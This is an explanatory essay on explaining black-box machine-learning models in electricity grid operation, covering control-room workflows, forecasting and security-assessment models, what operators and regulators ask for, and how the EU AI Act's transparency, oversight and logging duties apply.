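# Explaining black-box machine-learning models in power systems to operators, regulators and courts

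## How grids are run and where machine learning enters

An electricity grid connects power stations to customers through lines, transformers and switches. The system operator is the organisation that keeps the high-voltage part, called the transmission grid, in balance and within its physical limits. System operators have begun to use machine-learning models, which are programs that learn a relation between inputs and outputs from past or simulated cases. The models forecast demand, estimate whether the grid could survive a breakdown and suggest ways around overloaded lines. Many are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Researchers have therefore proposed methods that explain a model's output after the fact, and they often justify these methods by saying that control-room staff, regulators and courts need such explanations.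 How good that justification is depends partly on the work these people do and on what they can already check without an explanation.

### From the day before to real time

Nobody can yet store electricity cheaply in bulk, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. Electricity also spreads over every path open to it, so operators can't steer it down a chosen line. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States, attributes most of the difficulty of running a grid to these facts.

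A grid's frequency shows whether generation and demand are in balance. Alternating current runs at 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, because the spinning generators slow down, and rises when generation exceeds demand. Governors on the generators automatically correct small deviations within a fraction of a second. If the frequency falls very far, other equipment disconnects whole groups of customers, because the entire system might otherwise collapse.

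The system operator also has to assume that something will break. A contingency is the sudden loss of a line, a generator or another element. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must at all times be able to lose its most important single element without pushing the rest beyond their limits. These limits concern heat in the lines, voltage, and stability, which includes whether the generators keep turning in step with one another. Checking that the grid would stay within them is called security assessment. After a real loss, according to FERC, the operator has at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back to a condition in which it could survive the next one. European rules have the same basic requirement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid can be in an "alert state" while every flow and voltage is still within limits, for instance because reserves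 have been more than 20% short for over half an hour and nothing can make up the difference.

Much of the work of running a grid happens the day before the power is delivered. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) explains that Europe's day-ahead power market takes account of the lines between its price zones but ignores those inside them. Germany has much of its wind power in the north and offshore and much of its demand in the west and south, so the accepted trades can exceed what the lines between these areas can carry. Planners at the system operator compute the expected flows and look for congestion, where the planned flow would overload a line or transformer. They try switching first, because rearranging the connections inside a substation costs nothing. They have about 45 minutes for this step in Germany and aim for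 less than 30 in Belgium. They clear the remaining congestion by redispatch (paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more) or countertrading (trading power against the direction of the overload). German congestion management cost €2.9 billion in 2024.

On the day itself, the control room takes over, and *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes its routine in North America. Thousands of measurements arrive every few seconds, and a program called the state estimator turns them into a consistent picture of the grid. Contingency analysis then removes one element after another from that picture and recalculates the flows each time. For the western part of the continent, a single run can cover more than 9,000 contingencies. The reliability standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most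 utilities do one every five minutes. If a contingency would break a limit, control-room operators first try measures that cost nothing, such as switching a capacitor or a line. They then change what the generators produce, and cut off customers only as a last resort.

### Why people can check the classical tools

The programs behind this routine all solve physical equations. Power entering any point of the network must equal power leaving it. In the simplified version that planners use for quick studies, the flow on a line is P = (θ₁ − θ₂)/x, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends (roughly, the timing of the alternating voltage there) and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Solving one set of these linear equations gives every flow in the grid. The full version also includes voltage levels and reactive power, which swings back and forth to sustain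 voltage, and it takes longer to solve.

State estimation uses the same laws to work back from measurements to the state of the grid. It uses more measurements than it needs and finds the state that fits them best, so a broken meter's reading stands out as a poor fit. Optimisation programs search for the cheapest plan that satisfies the equations and the limits. Anyone who doubts such a plan can check whether it satisfies the equations.

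In a training-simulator example from Anderson and colleagues, one of three parallel lines between two substations is out of service, and the other two each carry 70% of their thermal limit. A control-room operator can reason that losing one more would load the last line to about 140% of its limit. Contingency analysis gives 134.8%. An engineer can trace the cause of the small difference, which is presumably that some of the power takes other routes.

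Classical tools can be wrong. Standard contingency analysis computes only the settled state after a loss and assumes that the grid reaches it safely, and one incorrect switch position in the data can make the result wrong. But people can trace such errors to a specific assumption or data entry. When a case fails to solve, the control-room operator treats it as a possible voltage collapse and usually calls an engineer.

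### Four uses of machine learning

Utilities forecast demand long before they had machine learning, and they now use learned models for the same task. The models use past demand, weather forecasts and the calendar to predict the quantity of power for each coming interval. For wind and solar output, weather matters most. Planners use the forecasts to schedule generation and reserves, and control-room operators use them to see a steep rise or fall coming. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's load, also forecasts some newer quantities. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools for predicting how much charge the batteries on its grid hold and how much power large flexible loads will draw. These tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast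 is the average of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network covers some extreme weather. One of the seven is a single decision tree, which a person can read as a chain of if-then questions, but the average of all seven can't be read that way. This is less of a problem for forecasts because meter readings show how far off they were within hours or days.

Security assessments are harder to check. To find out whether generators would stay in step after a fault, engineers simulate the aftermath in small time steps, but on a large grid this takes too long to do in real time for every contingency. They can instead run many simulations in advance and train a classifier on the results. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) describes the usual method. The inputs are the active and reactive power at each point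 on the grid, the voltage levels and the voltage angles, all taken before any fault. Each simulated case is labelled stable if the index (360 − |Δδ|)/(360 + |Δδ|) is positive, where Δδ is the largest angle in degrees between any two generators after the fault. For a given contingency, the trained model then estimates whether the grid would be stable or unstable, minutes to hours ahead, so operators can act before a fault occurs.

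Researchers long favoured decision trees and similar methods for this task, partly because people could interpret them, and later added deep neural networks. Arowolo and colleagues use a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that its developers had already trained on 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes the simulated grid cases as context and needs no retraining. With only 120 labelled cases per contingency, it reached an average macro F1 score of about 90% on a 68-node test grid. Macro F1 gives the stable and unstable classes equal weight. This is a good result, but the model is far harder to interpret than a decision tree. An engineer who doubts its prediction for a contingency can run the simulation it replaced, if there is enough time.

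Control rooms have been slow to adopt such models. In 2024 Anderson and colleagues judged that few if any machine-learning tools for contingency analysis had reached them. They attributed this to the grid's changing layout, which makes valid training data hard to produce, rather than to opacity. Arowolo and colleagues also name poor performance on changed layouts as a key obstacle. Explanations alone may therefore not lead control rooms to adopt these models, since an explanation does not make a model more accurate when its training cases no longer resemble the grid.

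Tools that advise on congestion use forecast generation and demand, the grid's layout and its limits to propose switching actions, such as opening a coupler or moving a line to another busbar. Planners or control-room operators decide whether to carry them out. The label "AI" can mislead here. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, but according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), it screens options with fast power-flow calculations. GridOptions comes from TenneT, the Dutch system operator, which employs one of the first paper's co-authors. It presents evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to the operator. The second paper also reports that use of the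 tool has shown that even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10–20%.

The tool that Westerbeck and colleagues built, which two European system operators are evaluating, alters switch settings at random and keeps the promising ones, so it is not a learned black box either. It tests tens of thousands of candidates per second with the simplified equations and puts a selection through the full ones, and the whole process takes under 15 minutes. Staff still have to study short circuits and dynamic stability where necessary. Researchers have also developed programs that learn to give such advice, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy by trial and error in a simulator. A planner can check its proposals in the same way, by calculating the flows they would cause. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues,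 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory of transmission and distribution companies, describes this arrangement in general terms, with a neural network proposing an action and a physics-based check verifying it. The check shows whether the proposal would work, but not whether the program missed a better one, or why.

Protective relays, an older technology, make the fastest decisions in fault detection. They measure current and voltage and trip a circuit breaker on their own. Machine learning is mostly used alongside them, on data from smart meters and phasor measurement units (sensors that may take 30 readings a second) or on drone photographs. It outputs an alarm, a type of fault or a probable location, which goes to a control-room operator or a repair crew. The utility Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure, and Stewart and colleagues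 report 536 prevented outages. They also point out that serious faults are rare, so a company with a dozen recorded transformer failures may have too little data to train a model. Physics gives some protection against false alarms. A dip in voltage and frequency across the whole system is probably real, while a dip at one sensor may only mean that the sensor is faulty, which a crew can usually check by visiting the site.

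### What a black box is, and what an explanation of it explains

A model can be a black box because it is too complex to understand even with full access, or because its workings are kept secret. ERCOT uses "black boxes" in the first sense. An engineer could print out every number inside a neural network and still not know why it classed this evening's grid as unstable. With a secret model, somebody knows how it works, or could find out, but the user isn't allowed to look. Stewart and colleagues describe how this situation arises. Large utilities can build and test their own models, while smaller ones often buy products with the AI already inside and lack the bargaining power to have vendors change them. If a secret model is simple, a contract clause or a regulator's order requiring disclosure would be enough to open it, but disclosure doesn't make a complex model understandable. A vendor's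 neural network can be both secret and complex.

Post-hoc explanation methods are separate from the model and explain its outputs after training. Many of them only require running the model on chosen inputs and observing the outputs, so a utility could in principle apply them to a vendor's model without access to its internals. ERCOT's list of these methods includes SHAP and LIME, which assign each input a share of the result, and counterfactual explanations, which describe how different inputs would have changed it.

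Some explanations concern one output and others the whole model. If a demand forecast for Tuesday evening is unusually high, an explanation of that output might attribute most of the excess to the forecast temperature. An explanation of the model might rank inputs by their average importance over a year, with temperature first and public holidays near the bottom. This ranking can mislead someone who wants to understand a single forecast, because an input that hardly matters on average may account for nearly all of the forecast on one day.

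It is easy to confuse an explanation of the model with an explanation of the physical event. Suppose a classifier predicts that the grid will become unstable if a certain line fails. An explanation of the model might be that its output depended mainly on the voltage angle at one substation. An explanation of the physics would be that losing the line forces power onto a longer route, and a group of generators then speeds up and falls out of step. The two may agree. But a model can also depend on an input that merely tends to accompany the danger, such as high imports from a neighbour, and then a faithful explanation of the model is a poor guide to what to do about the grid. A physical explanation that sounds right to an engineer may also have little to do with how the model reached its output. If the prediction is false, there is no instability to explain, and only an explanation of the model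 could help someone find the mistake.

### Who asks why

A control-room operator wants an explanation to decide whether to act on a model's output or overrule it, sometimes with 15 minutes to fix the problem. Anderson and colleagues write that operators in the United States mostly come from line and substation crews or from running reactors and power systems on naval vessels. They recognise situations from experience, follow written procedures, talk to other people and distrust new technology until it has proved consistent. The information they can use is mostly physical, such as which line is affected, how badly, and what would relieve it. An engineer has days and wants an explanation to find faults in the model, decide whether it still holds after the grid has changed, or retrain it. Of all the people who ask, the engineer has the clearest use for an explanation of the model itself.

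Regulators want to know whether the company met its obligations. They might ask before approving a tool or after an incident, and would care how the model behaves across many cases as well as in one. The framework of Leyli-abadi and colleagues includes a regulatory officer who checks final decisions for compliance. A court examines a single past event to assign responsibility, and hears from opposing parties. Regulators and courts may care as much about traceability, the ability to reconstruct which data and model version led to an output, as about why the model produced that output.

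People affected by grid decisions may also want explanations. The owner of a power station that had to reduce its output may want to claim payment, check that competitors were treated the same way, or bid differently the next day. The useful answer will often be about something other than a model. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous input data, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. A trader who lost money that way would want to know about the bad data. A customer might ask why the power went off, or why the company suspects a household of stealing electricity, and would use the answer to complain or correct a mistake.

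The research literature began nearer the top of this list. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques for energy and power systems* (Machlev, Heistrene and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the early work and argued that explanations are needed because power systems demand a high level of accountability and experts find it hard to trust or justify a black box's recommendations. ERCOT gave much the same reason in 2025. According to a summary from TalTech, the Estonian university where co-author Juri Belikov works, experts plan and run the grid using knowledge they have built up over time, so they may be reluctant to follow a model whose reasons they cannot see. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the nature of the job. It also treats trusting a recommendation and justifying one as the same problem, although trust is needed before a decision and justification may be needed months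 later, in front of somebody else. The same summary lists "incorrect confidence" among the obstacles, which complicates the argument from trust, because an explanation that makes people more willing to follow a model does harm whenever the model is wrong.

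## What operators and industry bodies say they need

In February 2025, two ERCOT staff members, Tirupati and Fu, told an artificial-intelligence conference why a system operator would want explanations. In *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (2025), they say an application must be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable. The reasons they give are keeping the power on, regulatory compliance, legal disputes, financial implications, data retention and risk management. They do not define the requirements or say which reason supports which requirement.

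The list follows a table of ERCOT's main applications, most of them classical programs such as state estimation and contingency analysis, so it seems to apply to all of ERCOT's software. A learned model would then have to meet a standard that is easier for programs that solve physical equations. One of ERCOT's programs sets how much each power station should produce and calculates real-time prices. If a trader disputed a price, ERCOT would have to find the input data and show that they give the same price again. Stored data and a reproducible program would be enough for that, unless a learned model had affected the price, in which case ERCOT would also have to explain the model.

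Tirupati and Fu also present four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A system should explain its outputs, and its audience should be able to understand the explanations. The explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached its outputs, which researchers call faithfulness. The system should also detect when it lacks the confidence or the data to give a reliable answer. A chart can be clear to control-room staff but unfaithful to the model, and a system can warn that a case is unfamiliar without explaining anything.

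Their worked example is a forecast of large flexible loads, big consumers that can cut their demand when prices rise or the grid is under strain. They write that explanations can show how the weather, the time, prices and the state of the grid influence these consumers, and so lead to more accurate forecasts. This could happen if, for example, an engineer saw that the model barely responded to prices, suspected the price data and corrected them. But the presentation gives no forecast errors before and after such a correction. It also assumes that the factors influencing the forecast also influence the consumers, which is true only if the model has learned the real causes. ERCOT's experience was still limited at the time. Besides forecasting battery charge and flexible loads, it used AI to detect cyber threats, and was still developing tools for market anomalies and document search.

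ERCOT claimed more in its white paper that August. It describes an explainable model that runs beside the learned one and ensures that the results are accurate, understandable and trustworthy. But an explanation doesn't correct a wrong output, and at best helps somebody notice it.

When people in the industry talk about trust or transparency, they can mean at least four different things:

| Need | What the person wants to know | What could answer it |
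|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why did the model give this output? | The inputs that mattered most, or a physical reason |
| Traceability | Which data, model version and steps led to it? | Stored inputs, version numbers and logs |
| Known limits of validity | Can the model handle this case? | A warning when conditions differ from the training data |
| Proof of performance | How often is the model right, and on which cases? | Tests, simulations and trial operation |

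### Being able to question a result

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, published a white paper on AI in operations in November 2024. NERC wants control-room operators to be able to question an AI tool's output, and compares this to the checks they make on the state estimator. Those checks are hard to match because errors in state estimation often leave visible signs, while a neural network that wrongly classes the grid as stable gives no sign of the error unless its developers add one.

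NERC also warns that users drift from verifying a tool's answers to accepting them unchecked. Explanations might slow this drift by giving users something specific to check, but users might equally start skipping the explanations once the tool has been right for several months. Marot, Bessa and colleagues raise a similar concern in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a brochure for CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers. They cite concerns from financial markets, where AI is already widespread, about over-reliance on technology and a shrinking role for human judgement. They argue that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how the AI's outputs affect operations.

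Stewart and colleagues make the bluntest demand, "no black boxes in the control room", in their September 2025 Idaho National Laboratory review. Their practical recommendations are more modest. They want operators and engineers to understand, at least roughly, why a model recommends an action, and the screen to show the model's confidence and the factors that influenced it most. They also suggest that a utility may do better to choose a decision tree or a linear model where one is adequate, because engineers and regulators can follow it more easily. These are the four researchers' own judgements, and they did not survey operators.

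Stewart and colleagues give an example of a good explanation: a sentence telling the operator that the AI adjusted a voltage regulator because high load had pushed the voltage at one point past a threshold. An operator could immediately check that against the voltage readings. But the sentence explains the physics, and if a neural network made the adjustment, its output may have depended on something else. They also cite NERC's warning that people often assume an AI reasons as they do, an assumption that a fluent physical explanation could strengthen.

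Explanations may be easiest to use in equipment inspection. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports on a 2026 industry conference panel with speakers from the American utilities Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company. The panel said that before a utility sends out a crew, it must understand why an AI system has flagged a possible defect. If the explanation is a drone photograph with the suspected crack marked, an experienced line worker can look at the spot and agree or disagree, which is much harder to do with a bar chart of voltage angles.

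Control-room operators also have little attention to spare. According to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), control rooms dealt with each change in the grid by adding applications and screens, until the amount of information began to get in the way of good decisions. The paper calls accountability and explainability "a must", but says only people could reasonably provide them at the time, so it argues that human operators should remain at the centre of decisions. A tool that explains every output gives operators more to read, so a useful explanation would probably have to replace something on the screen or appear only on request.

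### Reconstructing what happened

The trade press reported a more basic problem in October 2026. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's estimate, not based on a count of utilities. The article also reports that outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit are holding back wider use.

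Explaining why a system acted is a separate task from recording what it read and did, and even the records are hard to keep. Stewart and colleagues describe utilities that keep equipment data, outage history and weather data in separate databases, and whose teams may work from slightly different versions. Measurements also arrive at different intervals. The control room's main telemetry may arrive every four seconds and a weather feed every five minutes, while phasor measurement units report far more often than either. Before a model can use these measurements, software has to align them in time, discard bad readings, fill gaps and convert everything to comparable scales.

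Suppose an engineer wants to know in March why a model rated a line as safe at 18:05 one evening in January. The engineer needs the raw measurements, the version of the model used that evening, and the data-preparation software as it was then, because the model never saw the measurements in raw form. With these, the engineer can run the case again and should get the same output. Stewart and colleagues therefore recommend recording the source, time and unit of each piece of data and documenting every update to a model. Units and codes can matter a great deal, since a zero in the telemetry may mean that a sensor is offline.

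Explaining a decision later also depends on these records, because methods such as SHAP need the model and inputs that produced it. If the vendor has replaced the model since a decision in January, an explanation computed in March describes the replacement. A utility that wants to explain its decisions to a regulator months later therefore has to arrange for traceability first, and should probably settle in the contract whether the vendor keeps old versions.

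Newer tools that work with text add to the difficulty. California's system operator is piloting an assistant that picks out key words from free-text reports of equipment outages, links them to weather and grid data, and presents its findings in ordinary language. Reconstructing one of its answers would require knowing which reports it used and what they contained that day. The assistant's own explanation would not be enough, because it could omit a report that influenced the answer.

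### Knowing when the model is out of its depth

NERC's white paper includes a survey with 47 responses, covering what respondents use AI for, whether they find it hard to understand, and whether they would know when it had given a bad answer. Recognising a bad answer is a separate ability from understanding the model. A planner who doesn't know how a demand forecast works can still see by evening that it was 5% too low. An error in a security assessment, however, shows up only if the contingency occurs, so a model can wrongly class a case as stable every day for a year without anybody noticing. An explanation may not reveal the error either if the inputs it lists look sensible.

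Stewart and colleagues suggest several safeguards that don't require explaining the model. Software can check whether incoming data fall outside the range the model saw in training. A separate watchdog program can monitor the quality of the inputs and how long the model takes. A simple rule can block any recommendation that would break a physical limit. If the model's reported confidence is low, control should pass to a person or to conservative fixed rules, as when an autopilot hands control back to the pilot.

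Each of these safeguards has gaps. A range check that tests each input separately will pass an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as moderate wind and moderate demand with an unfamiliar set of lines out of service. Confidence scores come from the same model whose output may be wrong, and neural networks can assign high scores to cases unlike anything in their training data. Handing control to a person works only if that person can still do the job. Stewart and colleagues list the loss of human skill among the risks of automation, and the handover would tend to come in the most difficult situations.

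A model's limits also depend on how its developers made the training data. Simulations can supply faults that rarely occur in reality, and their data have no gaps or readings from broken sensors. But a simulation covers only situations that somebody thought to include, and Stewart and colleagues put its combined inaccuracies at around 10%. When a classifier reports a narrow margin of stability, that margin may therefore be more precise than the training data can support. Because the grid also changes, Stewart and colleagues recommend retraining or revalidating models perhaps once a year and after major changes, such as a new solar farm that a forecasting model has to take into account.

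Some limits would not show up in a check of any single model. Stewart and colleagues cite work by RAND, an American research institute, which found that decisions can become misaligned when some grid operators have AI assistance and others do not. This could happen even if each operator understood its own tool, because one operator's actions affect its neighbours. An explanation of one model's output would not cover those effects.

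### Evidence that it works

Utility executives seem to want proven products above all. In a survey reported by Fierce Sensors, an electronics trade publication, 62% said that proven technology would be most helpful in bringing AI into their companies. The publication calls this wish "near universal", though more than a third of respondents did not express it. Another 43% named a shortage of workers skilled in both traditional and advanced operations as an obstacle, and 41% named cost. A utility could accept a competitor's three-year record with a product as proof, even if no one had explained the product's outputs.

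Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative heard something similar when it prepared a report with partners including Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, and Terna, Italy's transmission system operator. Participants said adoption would depend on trusted data, secure deployment, validation, a prepared workforce and regulatory confidence. They did not list explanation, though it might contribute to regulatory confidence. Good test results would too, and regulators differ in what they ask for.

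At the T&D World panel, Erin Henley of Duquesne Light, who works on the utility's drone programme, put "repeatability over accuracy". She meant that a tool which performs consistently gives field staff confidence in its recommendations, even if it is not perfectly accurate. This fits what researchers have seen in control rooms, where operators distrust new technology until it has proved consistent. It is also a risky thing to reward. A model that overlooks the same kind of crack in every photograph is completely repeatable. Consistency is useful when people can learn where the tool fails and allow for it, so somebody still has to measure its accuracy. (Henley was talking about the tool's performance. Whether an explanation stays the same when someone recomputes it is a different matter.)

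Some proposals would collect the evidence in steps. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026), a German contribution to CIGRE's conference, divides the work into writing the requirements, developing the model offline and operating it online under supervision. A project must meet explicit criteria to move from one stage to the next. The paper applies the scheme to a tool that chooses settings for protective relays, where a bad setting could disconnect a healthy line or leave a faulty one connected. Under such a scheme, a model that fails its offline tests does not reach the control room, even if its outputs can be explained well.

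Stewart and colleagues recommend a similar path. A utility first runs the model in "shadow mode" for some months, where it makes suggestions but people still make the decisions. People then approve each of its actions. The model should act alone on specific functions only after it has met clear criteria, such as 99% of its recommendations proving correct. The amount of supervision should depend on the possible damage. A program that writes outage messages to customers can run by itself, but a person should supervise one that controls a transmission circuit breaker.

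A program can exceed the 99% figure and still be useless. If one case in 200 is unstable, a program that answers "stable" every time is right in 99.5% of cases. A utility would have to set separate targets for the dangerous cases, and it might not see any of them in a few months of shadow operation. It can add simulated cases, but that brings back the problem of what the simulation leaves out. Stewart and colleagues also list as a risk the lack of a standard way to test whether an AI model is safe for the grid in all circumstances, so utilities that ask for proven technology have no agreed way to judge whether a model qualifies.

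For slower work, a utility can keep the old method available alongside the new one. The Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid in part of the central United States, is developing an AI tool with Hitachi and Nvidia to study how proposed power stations would affect its network. These studies take 18 to 27 months, and the operator expects the tool to shorten them by up to 80%. Developers will still be able to choose a conventional study, so one who doubts the AI's finding could compare it with an ordinary engineering calculation. That calculation would probably be more convincing than a list of the inputs that influenced a neural network.

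### Who answered, and what they were asked

For the CIGRE survey, the broadest of these sources, Marot and colleagues collected answers from 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, between late 2022 and early 2023. They asked where organisations were using or considering machine learning, what stood in the way and what helped. They also sent a questionnaire to five system operators and one vendor, all from the working group that wrote the brochure. From this and a literature review they chose five uses to study closely: forecasting renewable generation, assessing dynamic security, managing alarms, inspecting equipment visually and relieving congestion. They based the choice partly on industry interest and partly on the maturity of the technology, so it leans towards uses that already had supporters.

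The CIGRE answers are nearly four years old, and 58 of the 109 participants were system operators. NERC's survey is more recent but smaller, with 47 responses, so each person accounts for about two percentage points. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with about 13 for CIGRE's system operators. The actual uncertainty is larger, because people who answer a survey about AI probably have stronger views on it, for or against, than their colleagues.

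A general question about AI also covers very different tools. Someone who uses a demand forecast every day and someone who has only heard about neural networks for security assessment may both answer that AI is hard to understand, though the second may be guessing. Their combined answers won't show which tools need explanations.

The speakers also had reason to emphasise explainable AI. Tirupati and Fu were addressing AI researchers on its "essential role". It was also one of the announced themes of the T&D World panel, whose moderator, Vikhyat Chaudhry, is a co-founder of Buzz Solutions, which sells AI for inspecting power lines. Speakers in these settings were unlikely to call it unimportant. They may well believe what they said, but their statements are weak evidence of how explanation ranks against better data or a longer trial. The people named in these statements also tend to run software,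 inspection or innovation programmes, and control-room operators might have different priorities.

Even a large random survey of such operators would measure only what they want. People who ask for explanations can make no better decisions with them, or even worse ones. Measuring the benefit takes an experiment in which some people see the model's output with an explanation and others see only the output, with enough wrong outputs to compare how often each group catches them.

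## What laws and regulators' rules require

A law can require an explanation even if the explanation doesn't improve anyone's decisions. Researchers often cite regulation as a reason to explain grid models, and ERCOT's staff included compliance and legal disputes among their reasons. But much of this regulation imposes other duties, such as keeping records, putting a competent person in charge or justifying a cost. A company can meet some of these duties with a model that nobody can explain.

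Suppose a power company's machine-learning model for security assessment rates the loss of a line as harmless, but the line then fails and part of a city loses power. A duty to document would require the company to have test results from before it put the model into service. A duty to log would require a record of what the model did at the time. A duty to supervise would require someone on shift who could overrule the model, and a duty to justify would require the company to show that relying on it was reasonable. Only a duty to explain would require the company to say why the model rated the loss of that line as harmless.

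### Which grid models the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has its main requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count, and its second point covers AI systems that their makers intend as safety components in the supply of electricity. Recital 55 gives the reason, which is that the failure of such a component may endanger lives and health on a large scale. (Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves.)

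A grid company's model is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is a safety component, a term the EU clarified in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Software that serves only non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, determines the intended purpose. But if a congestion tool's failure would be dangerous, a vendor could not exempt the tool by describing it as a way to save on redispatch.

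The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the EU adopted the new definition. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft treats a system as high-risk only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", a condition that is not in the annex. Governments assign this status under a separate directive on resilience, so two grid companies could use the same model and only one be subject to the high-risk rules. The draft also interprets "safety component" narrowly, to mean something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.

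The Commission gives examples for electricity on its *Critical Infrastructure* page. It does not class demand forecasts as high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It treats forecasts of grid imbalances the same way. It accepts that an error in one could mislead market players and affect grid stability, but finds no direct link between the forecast and the harm. A system that warns the control room of an impending outage is also not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and an operator decides how to respond.

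Two of the examples are hard to tell apart. Both describe systems that detect anomalies in grid data. The first is high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, while the second, which detects anomalies for a human operator to check, is not. The Commission may have had less urgent uses in mind for the second example, which mentions future improvements to grid operation, but that example also describes the system as enriching the operator's decisions.

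None of the examples is a machine-learning model that assesses grid security. A classifier that warns of instability supports decisions about grid stability, which suggests that it is high-risk. But if conventional contingency analysis still runs alongside it, the classifier also resembles the outage warning, which is one precaution among several. A company that replaced the conventional analysis with the classifier would have a weaker case for exemption, because a wrong output could leave the control room unaware of a dangerous state. On this reading, the Act would apply mainly where staff no longer had an independent check.

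Whether congestion advice counts as a safety use is similarly uncertain. A provider could call it optimisation, and a planner can check each proposal by calculating the flows. But an overloaded line can overheat and sag, so a tool that prevents overloads serves safety at least in part. Among the uses of machine learning in grids, the strongest candidate for a safety use is probably a model that sets protective relays, because those relays exist to prevent damage and injury.

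Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a person's assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for critical infrastructure, since a system that directly protects equipment does more than a narrow task. The Commission acknowledges in the general principles section of its guidelines that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expected the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

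### When the rules apply

The Act's high-risk requirements, including those on logs, transparency and human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The EU said it delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but the amended rule does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

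If a company puts a system into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

However, grid models need regular retraining or revalidation, and the Omnibus does not settle whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design. A company could argue that it doesn't if the model's inputs, structure and purpose are unchanged, even though the retrained model may give different answers in the cases that matter most.

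### Transparency, supervision and logs

For high-risk systems, Article 13 comes closest to a duty to explain. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable".

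Interpreting an output and explaining it can be different tasks. Suppose a classifier gives a 93% probability that the grid will remain stable after a fault. To interpret this, an engineer needs to know whether about 93% of the test cases with that score were stable, and whether the tests included grid layouts like the current one. The engineer can find out both without knowing which inputs produced the score.

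Recital 72 gives some support for a stronger duty, because it connects transparency with concerns about opacity and says deployers should be able to understand how a system works. That is a reason to give engineers some account of the model. A duty to explain every output is harder to derive from the recital, because the words "where applicable" would then have little purpose.

Under Article 14, the people who supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". SHAP and LIME would fit that description, but the article requires neither. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

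The same article requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A provider who adds explanations has to consider both provisions, because an explanatory chart can also make a wrong output more convincing.

For traceability, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, the Act lists some of what the log must contain, including the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for electricity, so a log of alarms, times and outputs might satisfy the article but lack the measurements an engineer would need to run the model again.

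Most of the deployer's duties are in Article 26. The grid company must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, and check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months would often be enough after a blackout, when an investigation starts quickly, but pricing errors like ERCOT's can take longer to find.

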